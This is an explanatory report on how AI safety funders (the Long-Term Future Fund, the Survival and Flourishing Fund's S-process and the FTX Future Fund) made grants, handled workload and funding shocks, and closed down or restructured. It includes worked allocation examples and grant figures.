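The LTFF generally did not save money from one year to the next, because its managers had no special knowledge of when future donations would arrive and donors had complained about funds that spent too slowly. When donations fell, it therefore had to raise its threshold for making grants.

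The fund's threshold for grants stood at 2.0 until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and a large source of grants disappeared. The managers raised it to 2.5 and then, in the summer of 2023, to 2.9. The first increase alone would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). By July 2023 the fund was spending about $1 million a month and had $993,000 in reserve. It put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had already passed on hold. By spring 2024 the threshold had come back down to about its early 2023 level, so an applicant's chances depended partly on when they applied.

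Zhang and Parikh used invented but representative projects to show donors what each extra sum would buy over six months. With $1 million, the fund might pay a physics doctoral student $7,500 for a four-month move into AI safety. With $5 million, it could also afford $15,000 to translate a series of essays about AI into Spanish. With $10 million, it might send a student to present a paper that the fund's managers did not consider very important. These examples suggest that the fund's best grants were a poor guide to what the next donation would achieve.

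Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, and Bergal worked there while she chaired the fund. In 2023 the two organisations began to separate. For a transitional period Open Philanthropy gave $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million, and small donors gave enough to secure the full amount. The separation made the fund more independent, but its income now depended more on appeals to individuals.

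### What the fund achieved

By the time it closed, the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Total | Average grant | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | $1.3M | $38,000 | 16% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | $9.1M | $34,600 | 30% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 141 | $5.4M | $38,000 | 19% |
| 2025 | — | 20 | $1.2M | $58,000 | — |

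Manifund puts the fund's giving at around $5–6 million a year through 2024, but the amount varied widely from year to year. The 19% approval rate rises to 24% if applications that managers rejected without a full assessment are left out. For January 2022 to April 2023, the fund reported an acceptance rate of 37%, or 50% without those quick rejections. The 37% seems to omit applications that were still pending or had been withdrawn, because the fund's monthly averages imply nearly 1,200 applications and it paid only 327 grants.

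The grants varied widely in size and purpose. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent processors for his first technical safety project, in which models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks did not reliably follow them on hard ones. MATS received $316,000 in 2022, when it was still a young programme. The founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting website, received $200,000 that year, and one of them, Austin Chen, later started Manifund.

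The fund also paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for research that included sparse autoencoders, a method of finding human-interpretable patterns inside a language model. Anthropic published similar work at about the same time. Zhang considered the two efforts together to be some of the most meaningful safety research of 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft of the report objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable, because only it gave other scientists enough evidence to build on. Zhang admitted that he lacked the expertise to judge. Managers often had to rely on advisers in this way. They also warned donors that the grants they highlighted were probably better than average.

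### Why applicants waited

The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited very long. One person who applied in April 2023 emailed twice over four months without an answer, according to a comment on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), and the fund apologised. In a reply published with the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, EA Funds admitted that it was slower than it wanted to be but said other grantmakers were as slow or slower.

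Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while the managers still worked part-time, usually three to ten hours a week. The fund asked for at least five hours, but Bergal says that many worked less. At five hours a week each, the nine managers listed in mid-2023 would together have had about two hours for each new application, including discussion and paperwork.

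Rolling applications made this harder. Under the old rounds, managers could set aside one busy period, but now each application had its own deadline. After FTX collapsed, more people applied and each decision mattered more, since applicants had fewer alternatives. Managers left often, usually to concentrate on their main jobs, and Bergal had to check most of the decisions that a colleague had made alone. Hiring less experienced managers did not reduce her workload, because she did not know how far to trust their summaries and ended up reading the full applications herself.

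The shortage of time may also have affected who got money. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, wrote in reply to Bergal that she and her colleagues relied heavily on personal networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to succeed. Yet the fund existed partly to help people without connections. Kagan wrote that the managers also found it hard to judge new organisations with large budgets. She wanted full-time managers, who would have more time, even if they had less expertise. Her evidence is her own experience as a manager, and the published approval rates cannot be used to check it because they do not separate known applicants from strangers.

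In 2025 EA Funds delayed grants further by stopping legal checks and payments for all new grants in June and July, while it was merging with CEA (*EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July*, 2025). Managers could still assess applications. After the pause, the LTFF gave priority to registered charities and told individuals to expect a longer wait, according to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*. EA Funds still said on the same page that grants usually took no more than 21 days.

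A two-month pause cannot explain why giving fell by almost four-fifths that year. Lack of money doesn't seem to explain it either, since the fund still had about $3.7 million in August 2026, three times what it gave in 2025. The recorded total may rise as EA Funds adds older grants to its database, but only a very large increase would change the finding that giving fell sharply.

### Closing the fund

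The managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping down and closing the LTFF. In January 2022 some people had already discussed closing it, but several of the organisations that were supposed to replace it never appeared. By 2026 there were real alternatives. BlueDot alone had made more grants by November 2026 than the LTFF had in nine years, though most were much smaller.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), written by one of the managers, gives other reasons too. The managers had work that seemed more valuable to them, such as Habryka's new Lightcone Commons. The manager also doubted that the field mainly lacked hours for reading applications, and thought it had a greater need for people who notice important ideas that others have overlooked. The manager expected full-time grantmakers to be worse at this because they spend little time building organisations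 or doing research. Coefficient's staff had said almost the opposite in May, when they described AI safety as badly short of grantmakers. The LTFF's own history supports Coefficient on the practical need for grantmakers' time, because experts who gave the fund a few hours a week could not answer everyone on time.

The last reason was that grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics created legal work for CEA and sometimes put its reputation at risk, and the author had begun to avoid proposals that CEA would find difficult. Many of these proposals were for the unusual projects the LTFF was meant to support. The author called CEA's caution reasonable and said EA Funds was working on simpler procedures.

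The managers kept control of about three-quarters of the remaining money, $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other projects within the old remit. They contributed about $2 million of this to the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to a successor at EA Funds. Lightcone waived its 5% fee on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter pointed out that fees were the smaller problem, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

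Some of the managers also planned to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which they had announced as a spin-off from the LTFF in 2023. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same hits-based approach as Open Philanthropy's. The fund contributed about $2 million to the first Lightcone Commons round. Little else about it is public, and Manifund found no grant announcements on the fund's website. The fund currently supports only projects it finds itself and has no date for opening applications.

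### The Transformative AI Fund

The LTFF's successor is the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), named for AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. EA Funds chose a new name so that donors would judge the fund on its own record, since the LTFF's reputation rested on the judgement of people who were leaving. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had relied on the LTFF after evaluating it in 2023 but does not expect to review the new fund until early 2027, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds*.

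TAIF's full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis. The fund was hiring a full-time programme officer in August, but Lundin was still its only full-time member of staff on 1 November. It supports technical safety, governance, forecasting and field-building, with a small share for other questions such as whether AI systems could be sentient. It funds work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. Grants usually range from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Anyone can apply at any time.

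Its founders expect a large rise in donations from people who have grown rich through AI. They cite Nan Ransohoff's estimate that this wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what American philanthropists intend to give. Only organisations with staff and projects can use money on that scale. New organisations take time to build, so fewer will be ready if the fund waits until the donations arrive. Potential founders often have to choose between a secure job and months of uncertain fundraising, and a first grant of $25,000 may decide whether they try to start one.

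This is a good argument for making small grants early, though the size of the rise is only a forecast. It is less clear that an open application form will produce enough founders, since Coefficient's open calls had left many gaps unfilled. TAIF's founders reply that an open form can find projects no funder would have thought to request. They need much more money to test the idea, since the seed grant would pay for only 26 projects at the LTFF's old average of $34,600.

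TAIF has promised quarterly reports on its grants, its reasons for making them and its response times, with the first due before the end of 2026. By 1 November it had not published the first report, and EA Funds' public database listed no TAIF grants. The database had no entries from any of the EA Funds for July to September, so TAIF may have made grants that EA Funds had not yet published.

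## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines its evaluators' judgements, since 2019

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019, lets each evaluator direct a separate share of the money, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund's managers averaged their scores and compared the result with a threshold. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" in *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, meaning that it collects applications and organises their evaluation so that donors can decide where to give. Most of the money has come from Jaan Tallinn. A company called Survival and Flourishing Corp runs the grant rounds.

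Other donors have sometimes taken part. Six evaluators advised three funders in the second round of 2021, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021). One of the three was the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Manifund therefore seems mistaken in calling the 2026 round, which Moskovitz joined, the first with more than one funder. Manifund also reports that SFF puts its lifetime total at about $216 million. Subtracting the $64 million for 2026 leaves about $152 million for the first seven years.

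### Tallinn's priorities

Tallinn gives evaluators written guidance on what he most wants to support. As Manifund summarises it, one group of priorities would restrict AI through certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and off-switches. The other group covers constructive uses and safeguards: AI that assists human intelligence, AI for healthcare, "positive moralities", safety specifications for AI systems, and controls built into hardware.

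The guidance does not bind the evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has served as an evaluator four times, said after his first round in 2021 that evaluators had to balance their own judgement against what they thought Tallinn would want, since it was his money. The 2025 awards went well beyond Tallinn's list, including $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which checks synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and $750,000 for the forecasting site Metaculus.

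### How a round works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* credits the method to Tallinn, Habryka and the AI researcher Andrew Critch. The "S" stands for simulation. Participants still worked in a spreadsheet at the end of 2019, according to the *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement*. SFF has since built its own software.

Tallinn first chooses the evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders. In 2021 he drew up a list of candidates and picked from it partly at random, while aiming for a range of views and a mix of new and returning people. The evaluators looked through the applications and declared their conflicts of interest, and the group voted on each conflict. An evaluator with a serious conflict could answer questions about that applicant but could not give it money.

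Evaluators then estimate the marginal value of funding each organisation, which is how much good each further dollar would do. This value usually falls as an organisation receives more, because the first dollars pay for its most useful work. In 2021 evaluators described each organisation's marginal value as a curve set by three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between. They drew a similar curve for keeping money back until a later round.

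Next, the evaluators read one another's notes and meet several times to discuss the applicants. The software highlights where they disagree most, and they can revise their curves until near the end of the last meeting.

Tallinn also draws curves, which express how much he values letting each evaluator direct another dollar. The software gives the first $1,000 to the evaluator he rates highest at that point, then assigns it to the organisation where it would do the most good according to that evaluator's curves. It updates all the values and repeats the process until the budget runs out. No money moves during the simulation, so Tallinn can see how the grants would change if he trusted one evaluator more. He can adjust the final amounts, turn down a recommendation or make a grant that the evaluators did not recommend.

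### A worked example

Suppose two evaluators, A and B, have $300,000 each and take turns allocating it, $100,000 at a time, among three applicant organisations. The table shows how much each evaluator values an organisation's first, second and third $100,000.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 10, 6, 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Evaluator B | 4, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5 |

A first gives $100,000 to X, which A values at 10, and B gives $100,000 to Z, which B values at 9. On the second turn, each gives another $100,000 to the same organisation, which A values at 6 and B at 7. A would value a third $100,000 for X at only 2, so A gives the last $100,000 to Y, where A values it at 5. B gives the last $100,000 to Z, also valued at 5. X ends with $200,000, Y with $100,000 and Z with $300,000.

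Now suppose Tallinn trusts A more. He gives A $400,000 and two steps a turn, and gives B $200,000 and one step a turn. A puts two steps into X on the first turn and two into Y on the second, while B puts both of its steps into Z. Each organisation gets $200,000. Y gets $100,000 more than before and Z gets $100,000 less, although neither evaluator has changed its opinion. The real process uses $1,000 steps and has no fixed turns, since Tallinn's curves determine which evaluator places the next $1,000.

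Z receives money in both versions even though A thinks it worthless. A fund that required both evaluators to agree would have supported only X. SFF intends this result, and has said in its announcements that the system generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. If B multiplied every value by ten, the grants would stay the same, because only B's own ranking determines where B's money goes.

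The same rule creates a problem when A believes that Z is harmful. Z still gets funded if B is enthusiastic, just as it would if A merely thought Z useless. Philosophers call this kind of risk the unilateralist's curse, because when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member acts even if the others have good reason to object. Mowshowitz suggested letting evaluators enter negative values that everyone could see. In 2021 evaluators could keep a grant off the public list by objecting to it, but they voted to give up that power because not objecting would have looked like approval. By 2025 SFF marked disputed grants with asterisks. Ovelle Bio, a company recommended for $667,000, had two, meaning at least two evaluators publicly opposed the grant.

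Evaluators can also gain by hiding what they like. Suppose B has $500,000 and A still has $300,000. If both are honest, A pays for two steps of X and one of Y. B pays for Z, adds a third step to X and has no use for its last $100,000. But if A pretends not to care about X, A can spend everything on Y and leave B to pay for two steps of X. The grants are then worth 28 by A's own numbers, instead of 23. Mowshowitz saw many chances to do this in 2021 and believed that his colleagues had resisted them. The process depends on that restraint because the arithmetic doesn't prevent bluffing.

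### Speculation Grants

A Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round takes months, so the fund also has a faster route. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes about 40 "Speculators", each of whom can approve grants alone. In February 2025 their budgets averaged around $500,000 and totalled about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. A Speculation Grant can come within a week of the request, though SFF sets no deadline for Speculators to decide.

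A Speculation Grant also guarantees that SFF will consider the applicant in its next round. Applicants use one form to request the grant and apply to the round, and those who don't receive the grant may not be considered. Of the 88 grants SFF recommended in 2025, 82 went to projects that already had a Speculation Grant. Even a small Speculation Grant secures consideration. For example, the research organisation Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) received $20,000 from the Speculators and then $1.01 million from the round.

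Much of the selection therefore happens before the evaluators begin. Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, says the 2025 round had about 120 proposals. He gave this figure in a reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical essay by an evaluator in the 2026 round. By that count, about three-quarters succeeded. An applicant's chances were lower, because the 120 exclude most applicants whom no Speculator backed.

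SFF subtracts a Speculation Grant from the amount the round later recommends, and the applicant receives the difference. If the Speculator gave more than the round recommends, the applicant keeps the excess but receives nothing further. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, had a Speculation Grant of $20,000 and a recommendation of $754,000, so it was due another $734,000. The Secure AI Project had already received $520,000 when the round recommended $383,000, so it got nothing more. In 2025, seven grantees had Speculation Grants larger than their recommendations, by a total of $0.59 million.

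A Speculator's budget shrinks with every grant and then recovers by an amount that depends on how the next round's evaluators rate it. SFF calls this bookkeeping "impact futures" and explains it with an imaginary Speculator, Alice:

1. Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute. She has $150,000 left.
2. In the next round, the other evaluators' curves put a value on her grant. The scale counts the best dollar of the round as $1, so the grant can be worth at most $50,000. They value it at $33,000.
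3. Tallinn decides how much to put back into all the Speculators' budgets. He chooses three times the total value of their grants.
4. Alice's budget rises by 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, to $249,000.

If the evaluators had thought the grant worthless, Alice's budget would have stayed at $150,000. Speculators never own the money, but good predictions give them more of it to direct. The scheme rewards agreement with the next panel, which may be a poor guide to what a project achieves over ten years. It could also encourage recklessness if a grant's value cannot fall below zero, because a harmful project would reduce Alice's budget no more than a useless one, while a lucky success would increase it. SFF lets Speculators ignore the budget incentive and support projects they expect the evaluators to undervalue.

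### Matching pledges

In 2025 SFF began offering part of its money as matching pledges, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Tallinn promises to match what an organisation raises elsewhere, up to a limit. The organisation chooses the deadline and the rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar. To collect all of a $100,000 pledge at $2 for each outside dollar, it must raise $50,000.

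Applicants who accept this condition receive a boost in the simulation, because the software counts some of the benefit of the outside money. The lower the matching rate, the more outside money an applicant must raise. FAR.AI chose a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.9 million to collect its full $719,000 pledge. The Flourishing Future Foundation's rate was $3 per outside dollar, so it needed $90,000 to collect $270,000.

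SFF wants the pledges to bring in new donors and make grantees less dependent on its rounds. The pledges may do this for an organisation that has to persuade people to give. But an organisation that already expects $3 million from other funders can choose a low rate, gain the boost and collect the pledge without finding any new donors. SFF's figures do not distinguish between these cases.

### The 2025 round

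In *The SFF 2025 S-Process Grant Round*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) predicted grants of $10–20 million. The evaluators recommended $34.33 million, including $8.83 million in new matching pledges to 29 recipients. Excess Speculation Grants brought the total SFF expected to distribute to $34.92 million. The largest award, $2.04 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of AI development, and the smallest was $15,950. Eight organisations each received more than $1 million, together about a third of the money.

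Twelve evaluators worked in three tracks, as in 2024 (the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names some of them). Six were in the Main Track, three in a Fairness Track and three in a Freedom Track. Applicants could ask to be considered in the two smaller tracks, but evaluators often supported applications from outside their own track.

SFF also added a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which spends according to the average of everyone's curves. The software first adjusts the curves so that each person has equal influence. The table shows how the four sources combined, in thousands of dollars, using figures from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Some rows differ slightly from their totals because of rounding.

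| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1,530 | 361 | 0 | 144 | 2,035 |
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 286 | 47 | 48 | 402 | 783 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| AI Safety Camp | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

MIRI received almost all of its award from one track. FAR.AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI received more from the synthetic mean than from all the human evaluators combined, probably because many evaluators rated them well but few put them first. The synthetic mean partly corrects the system's tendency to favour projects with one passionate supporter, but it accounted for only $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

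Thirty of the 88 grants got all their money from a single track. That fits SFF's aim of funding what one person believes in, but the other evaluators may also have been willing to fund these grants. In the worked example, B sees value in X but doesn't fund it, because B values Z more and spends everything on Z.

Tallinn's trust in a track's evaluators mattered more than their number. The three Freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million, an average of $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million each in the Main Track and $0.6 million each in the Fairness Track. SFF had expected the Freedom evaluators to direct only $2–4 million in total, so applicants could hardly have predicted the result.

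The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can also use the evaluators' curves to estimate how it would have distributed a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the results of rerunning the simulation with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, would have received $220,000 more in the first case and $1.21 million more in the second. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which does not appear among the published awards, would have received $360,000 from the extra $5 million. Other donors can use these results to see which organisations would have been next to receive money. Most grantmakers cannot easily produce such a list, because they record only whether they approved a grant and for how much.

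### Little time, large requests and familiar names

Evaluators have complained about a lack of time since at least 2021, when six part-time evaluators allocated $9.6 million in one round. Mowshowitz wrote that some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants after remarkably little investigation, often a few hours' work by one person. He wrote that if he served again, he would hire assistants to look into every organisation before the evaluators started.

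Five years later, *SFF is very suboptimal* makes a similar complaint. SFF told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. One was to skim 150–200 applications in an hour and score each for interest, which would allow 18–24 seconds per application. The evaluator believed they had not read any application in full, and often saw colleagues working from AI summaries. Faulty software also deleted some of their notes. Ashkie replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could divide up the closer reading. Even so, 30 hours for 50 proposals is 36 minutes each, including meetings.

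Hurried evaluators may also draw curves that do not match their opinions. One began the 2026 round with curves in which no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and changed some of them after a colleague objected. A participant who thought they might be the evaluator described replied that the figure made more sense in context, but agreed with the essay overall. In 2021, Mowshowitz had noticed a related problem, that evaluators entered something closer to a ranking when taking the numbers seriously would have meant rating some organisations hundreds of times higher than others.

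The shape of the curves also means that applicants get more by asking for more. SFF's default in 2021 was a straight line from the value of the first dollar down to zero at the last useful dollar. If the first dollar is worth v, the line reaches zero at M dollars, and the budget runs out when the next dollar anywhere is worth c, an organisation receives M × (1 − c/v). For two equally good organisations, with v at 10 and c at 5, one that says it can use $200,000 gets $100,000, and one that says it can use $1 million gets $500,000. If the budget is smaller and c is 8, they get $40,000 and $200,000, which is still a fivefold difference.

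An evaluator can prevent this by estimating M independently, or by bending the curve so that the value stays high and then drops steeply. Both take time and a willingness to doubt the applicant's budget. Mowshowitz therefore advised applicants to ask for a lot and to have a credible plan for spending it. When he wrote that, SFF had more money than good applications. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that this had reversed by 2024, and that in 2025 many strong applicants were outgrowing what SFF could support. Competition lowers everyone's grant, but the formula shows that a large request still has an advantage.

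Evaluators have little time, which favours organisations they already know. In 2021 they relied heavily on existing impressions, and an applicant whom one of them knew personally needed less checking. Most of the money went to groups that openly identified with effective altruism, although SFF has no formal tie to the movement. Kagan described the same reliance on personal networks at the Long-Term Future Fund, which came out of effective altruism. Conflicts of interest occasionally hurt organisations that evaluators knew. Mowshowitz could not give to Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 because of one, and believed that this had cost it money.

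Speculation Grants may strengthen this advantage, because many of the Speculators lead or advise organisations in the same field. Yudkowsky is a Speculator, and MIRI, which he founded, received $215,000 in Speculation Grants in 2025. SFF does not say who approved the money, so this is evidence of a small field, not of favouritism. An outsider needs to convince only one of about 40 people, which is easier than convincing a committee, but must still reach one of them.

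### The case for separate judges

According to *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, evaluators in the S-process say what they would do with every possible budget and then compete to convince the donor. At a conventional foundation, the donor sets a direction and leaves the details to staff. Habryka argues that a foundation's staff share a reputation and so have a reason to present a united front. SFF's evaluators have much less reason to protect one another, and a donor who hears them disagree can learn which questions are still open.

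This independence also benefits people outside SFF. Evaluators may publish their assessments if they respect applicants' privacy and colleagues' anonymity, and Mowshowitz turns his into a guide for other donors. Grantmaking staff rarely criticise their employer as bluntly as the 2026 evaluator criticised SFF. That evaluator still judged SFF clearly better than nothing and guessed that its grants achieved over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

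A panel of independent judges with varied contacts gives an unknown applicant several chances to find a supporter. But it reduces the advantage of applicants the judges already know less than one might expect, because Tallinn chooses the panel and many of its members come from the same community. The panel also changes from round to round, so nobody is responsible for following a grantee over several years, as a grant investigator at Open Philanthropy could. Evaluators may not know when Good Ventures would willingly fund an organisation in full, and so may spend Tallinn's money where it adds little.

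Many of the other faults come from how SFF runs the S-process rather than from its design. Better software, shorter forms and paid researchers would not make the evaluators less independent. Speed is harder to improve while SFF holds one main round a year and takes about five months from the deadline to a decision. Speculation Grants help applicants who need money sooner, but large awards still wait for the round. Habryka's Lightcone Commons keeps the competing evaluators and aims for much more frequent rounds. Mowshowitz presents it as a complement to SFF in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*.

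## The FTX Future Fund, its collapse and the funders that followed, 2022 to 2024

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, perhaps as much as $1 billion. SFF, by comparison, took seven years to distribute about $152 million. Most of the Future Fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with three colleagues, including the philosopher Will MacAskill. Their remit was humanity's long-term prospects, so they supported work on pandemics, forecasting and economic growth as well as AI.

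In 2022, the FTX Future Fund's staff experimented with three methods of giving and reported the results in June. The table uses figures from that report (FTX Future Fund, 2022), which rounds its totals and lists the open call at $26 million in one place and $27 million in another.

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $185,000 | 60 | $11M |
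| Open call | 69 | $26M | $380,000 | 15 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | $2.9M | 1 | $5M |
| All | 262 | $132M | $500,000 | 76 | $20M |

AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money, and regrantors made most of the AI grants.

### The open call

The open call lasted three weeks, until 21 March. Applicants filled in an online form, and new organisations added a one-minute video. Applicants had to estimate how much their project could usefully spend each year at its largest, because the staff hoped to find ideas that could grow to use tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Universities could claim at most 10% for overheads.

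The fund received more than 1,700 applications and supported 69 of them, or 4%. Staff had promised to decide most cases within 14 days and roughly managed it, although about 12% of applications took longer. First reviewers scored each application out of ten. A fifth of the applications scored six or more, and the fund supported 18% of those, which accounted for about 60 of the 69 grants. Staff spent much of their time debating borderline cases and said they would try to avoid this in any future call.

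They had hoped to attract founders of technology companies who were new to the field, but most of the promising applications came from people who already worked in it or belonged to the effective altruism movement. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but they wanted to start at that size, while the staff wanted projects that would start small and grow if they succeeded. One reader replied that three weeks was too short for a person with a full-time job and no contacts in the field to work out a fundable idea. If so, the short deadline explains the disappointing result better than the open-call format does.

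### Regrantors and staff-led grants

The regranting programme began with about 20 people and grew to more than 100 in April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The FTX Future Fund (2022) told regrantors to look for projects its staff would probably miss, and warned that it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that other funders already supported. It did not publish the regrantors' names.

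A regrantor found the project, dealt with the grantee and sent a recommendation to the staff. The staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually approved it within 72 hours, and arranged payment. Regrantors earned fees based on the number and quality of their grants, including whether the fund later chose to support a project they had started. More than 50 other people could recommend grants through a short form but had no budget. The staff assigned people to the two groups partly at random.

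One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a Berkeley law student, and offered him funding to work on biosecurity policy. The staff approved the grant within 24 hours, so Leach could accept it before he had to respond to a law firm's job offer. Open Philanthropy's investigations and SFF's main rounds could not have finished that quickly.

Most regrants were small, including more than 20 grants of $3,000–20,000 for students to spend a summer on research, mainly in AI safety. But 11 grants of at least $500,000 made up $23 million of the $31 million total. The largest listed, $5 million, went to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more.

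Over half of the fund's money went to staff-led grants. The largest was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy for its own grantmaking, and about $14 million went to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The staff-led grants resembled Open Philanthropy's early work, except that the fund made 25 of them in under four months.

### Which method worked best?

The staff thought regrants were about as good as the fund's other grants, but they preferred regranting because most of the projects were new to them and each dollar granted took less than half as much staff time as in the open call. Although they expected staff-led grants to be good, they thought the best of those projects would mostly have found funding elsewhere.

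About 80% of regrant money went to projects that the staff would probably have been happy to fund without deferring to the regrantor. This suggests that regrantors contributed mainly by finding projects, and that they replaced the staff's judgement with their own for only about $6 million of grants.

All these assessments were first impressions from the programme's designers, formed before most projects could have produced results. The comparison of staff time may also overstate the advantage of regranting, because regrantors did much of the work that staff did in the open call. Random assignment made it possible to learn more later by comparing people who had budgets with people who could only recommend grants. The staff planned a systematic review after the trial ended in the autumn, but FTX collapsed a few weeks later.

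### Unpaid grants and bankruptcy claims

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the honesty of the business that funded the grants. They expected many promised grants to go unpaid but gave no total. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). A jury convicted him in November 2023.

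Grantees who were still waiting for their money now had to find another funder, and those who already had it could be asked to return it. Under US law, the lawyers and managers who gather a bankrupt company's assets for its creditors can try to recover some payments the company made before it failed, even from people who knew nothing of any fraud. This is called a clawback, and a grantee could face one even after spending the grant on salaries, as agreed.

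In the largest known settlement, Effective Ventures paid $26,786,503, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Effective Ventures was the group of charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. It said in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that the money had come either from FTX or from donors who knew about this use and supported it. A law firm that Effective Ventures hired found no evidence that anyone there knew of the criminal fraud. The group then decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, partly because the crisis had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many within the same legal structure.

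Lightcone Infrastructure could not return its grants as easily because, by its own account, it had received about $4 million and spent almost all of it by the time FTX failed. It offered the bankruptcy estate a large part of its remaining assets and cash, but the estate refused without proposing another figure. Lightcone then asked its other funders for money to settle the claim, and Open Philanthropy declined.

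For most grantees in the United States, the risk of a new claim by the FTX estate ended in November 2024, when the two-year limit passed. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* notes that the estate seems not to have sought an extension, but that the limit did not protect anyone the estate had already sued or anyone who had agreed to give it more time. Grantees abroad may face longer limits under their own countries' laws. One in New Zealand was waiting for a six-year limit to pass, though he thought a claim over a small grant unlikely.

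### Emergency money

Nonlinear, a small charity, offered less than $10,000 each to grantees who had lost their funding, through a form that took under ten minutes. Its limited funds came from its own staff and a few other donors. Open Philanthropy was the only funder large enough to replace many of the lost grants.

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* invited people working on AI risk, biosecurity or the growth of effective altruism to send the proposals they had already written for the Future Fund. Grantees who wanted to set aside their FTX money for the company's creditors could also apply. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner if an applicant had an urgent deadline. It warned that it would judge these applications by the same standard as others and might reject a sizeable fraction.

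One commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy had considered promising to cover any clawbacks. That might have cost less than replacing every grant, because many grantees would never have faced a claim. Open Philanthropy did not expect to make such an offer. Another commenter warned, with good reason, that creditors are more likely to sue and less willing to settle cheaply when they know someone with money will pay.

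### The higher threshold elsewhere

The collapse also hurt people who had never applied to the Future Fund, because its grantees now competed with them for other donors' money. Suppose a funder has $100 million and receives $150 million of good proposals, so it can fund two-thirds of them. If grantees of a failed funder then submit another $100 million of equally good proposals, the first funder can fund only 40% of the total.

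In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and effective altruism while it decided how far to raise its standard for grants. It still honoured earlier promises and made some urgent grants. Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* gives other reasons for a higher standard, including the fall in Meta's share price, which had reduced the money available, and the growing number of people seeking grants.

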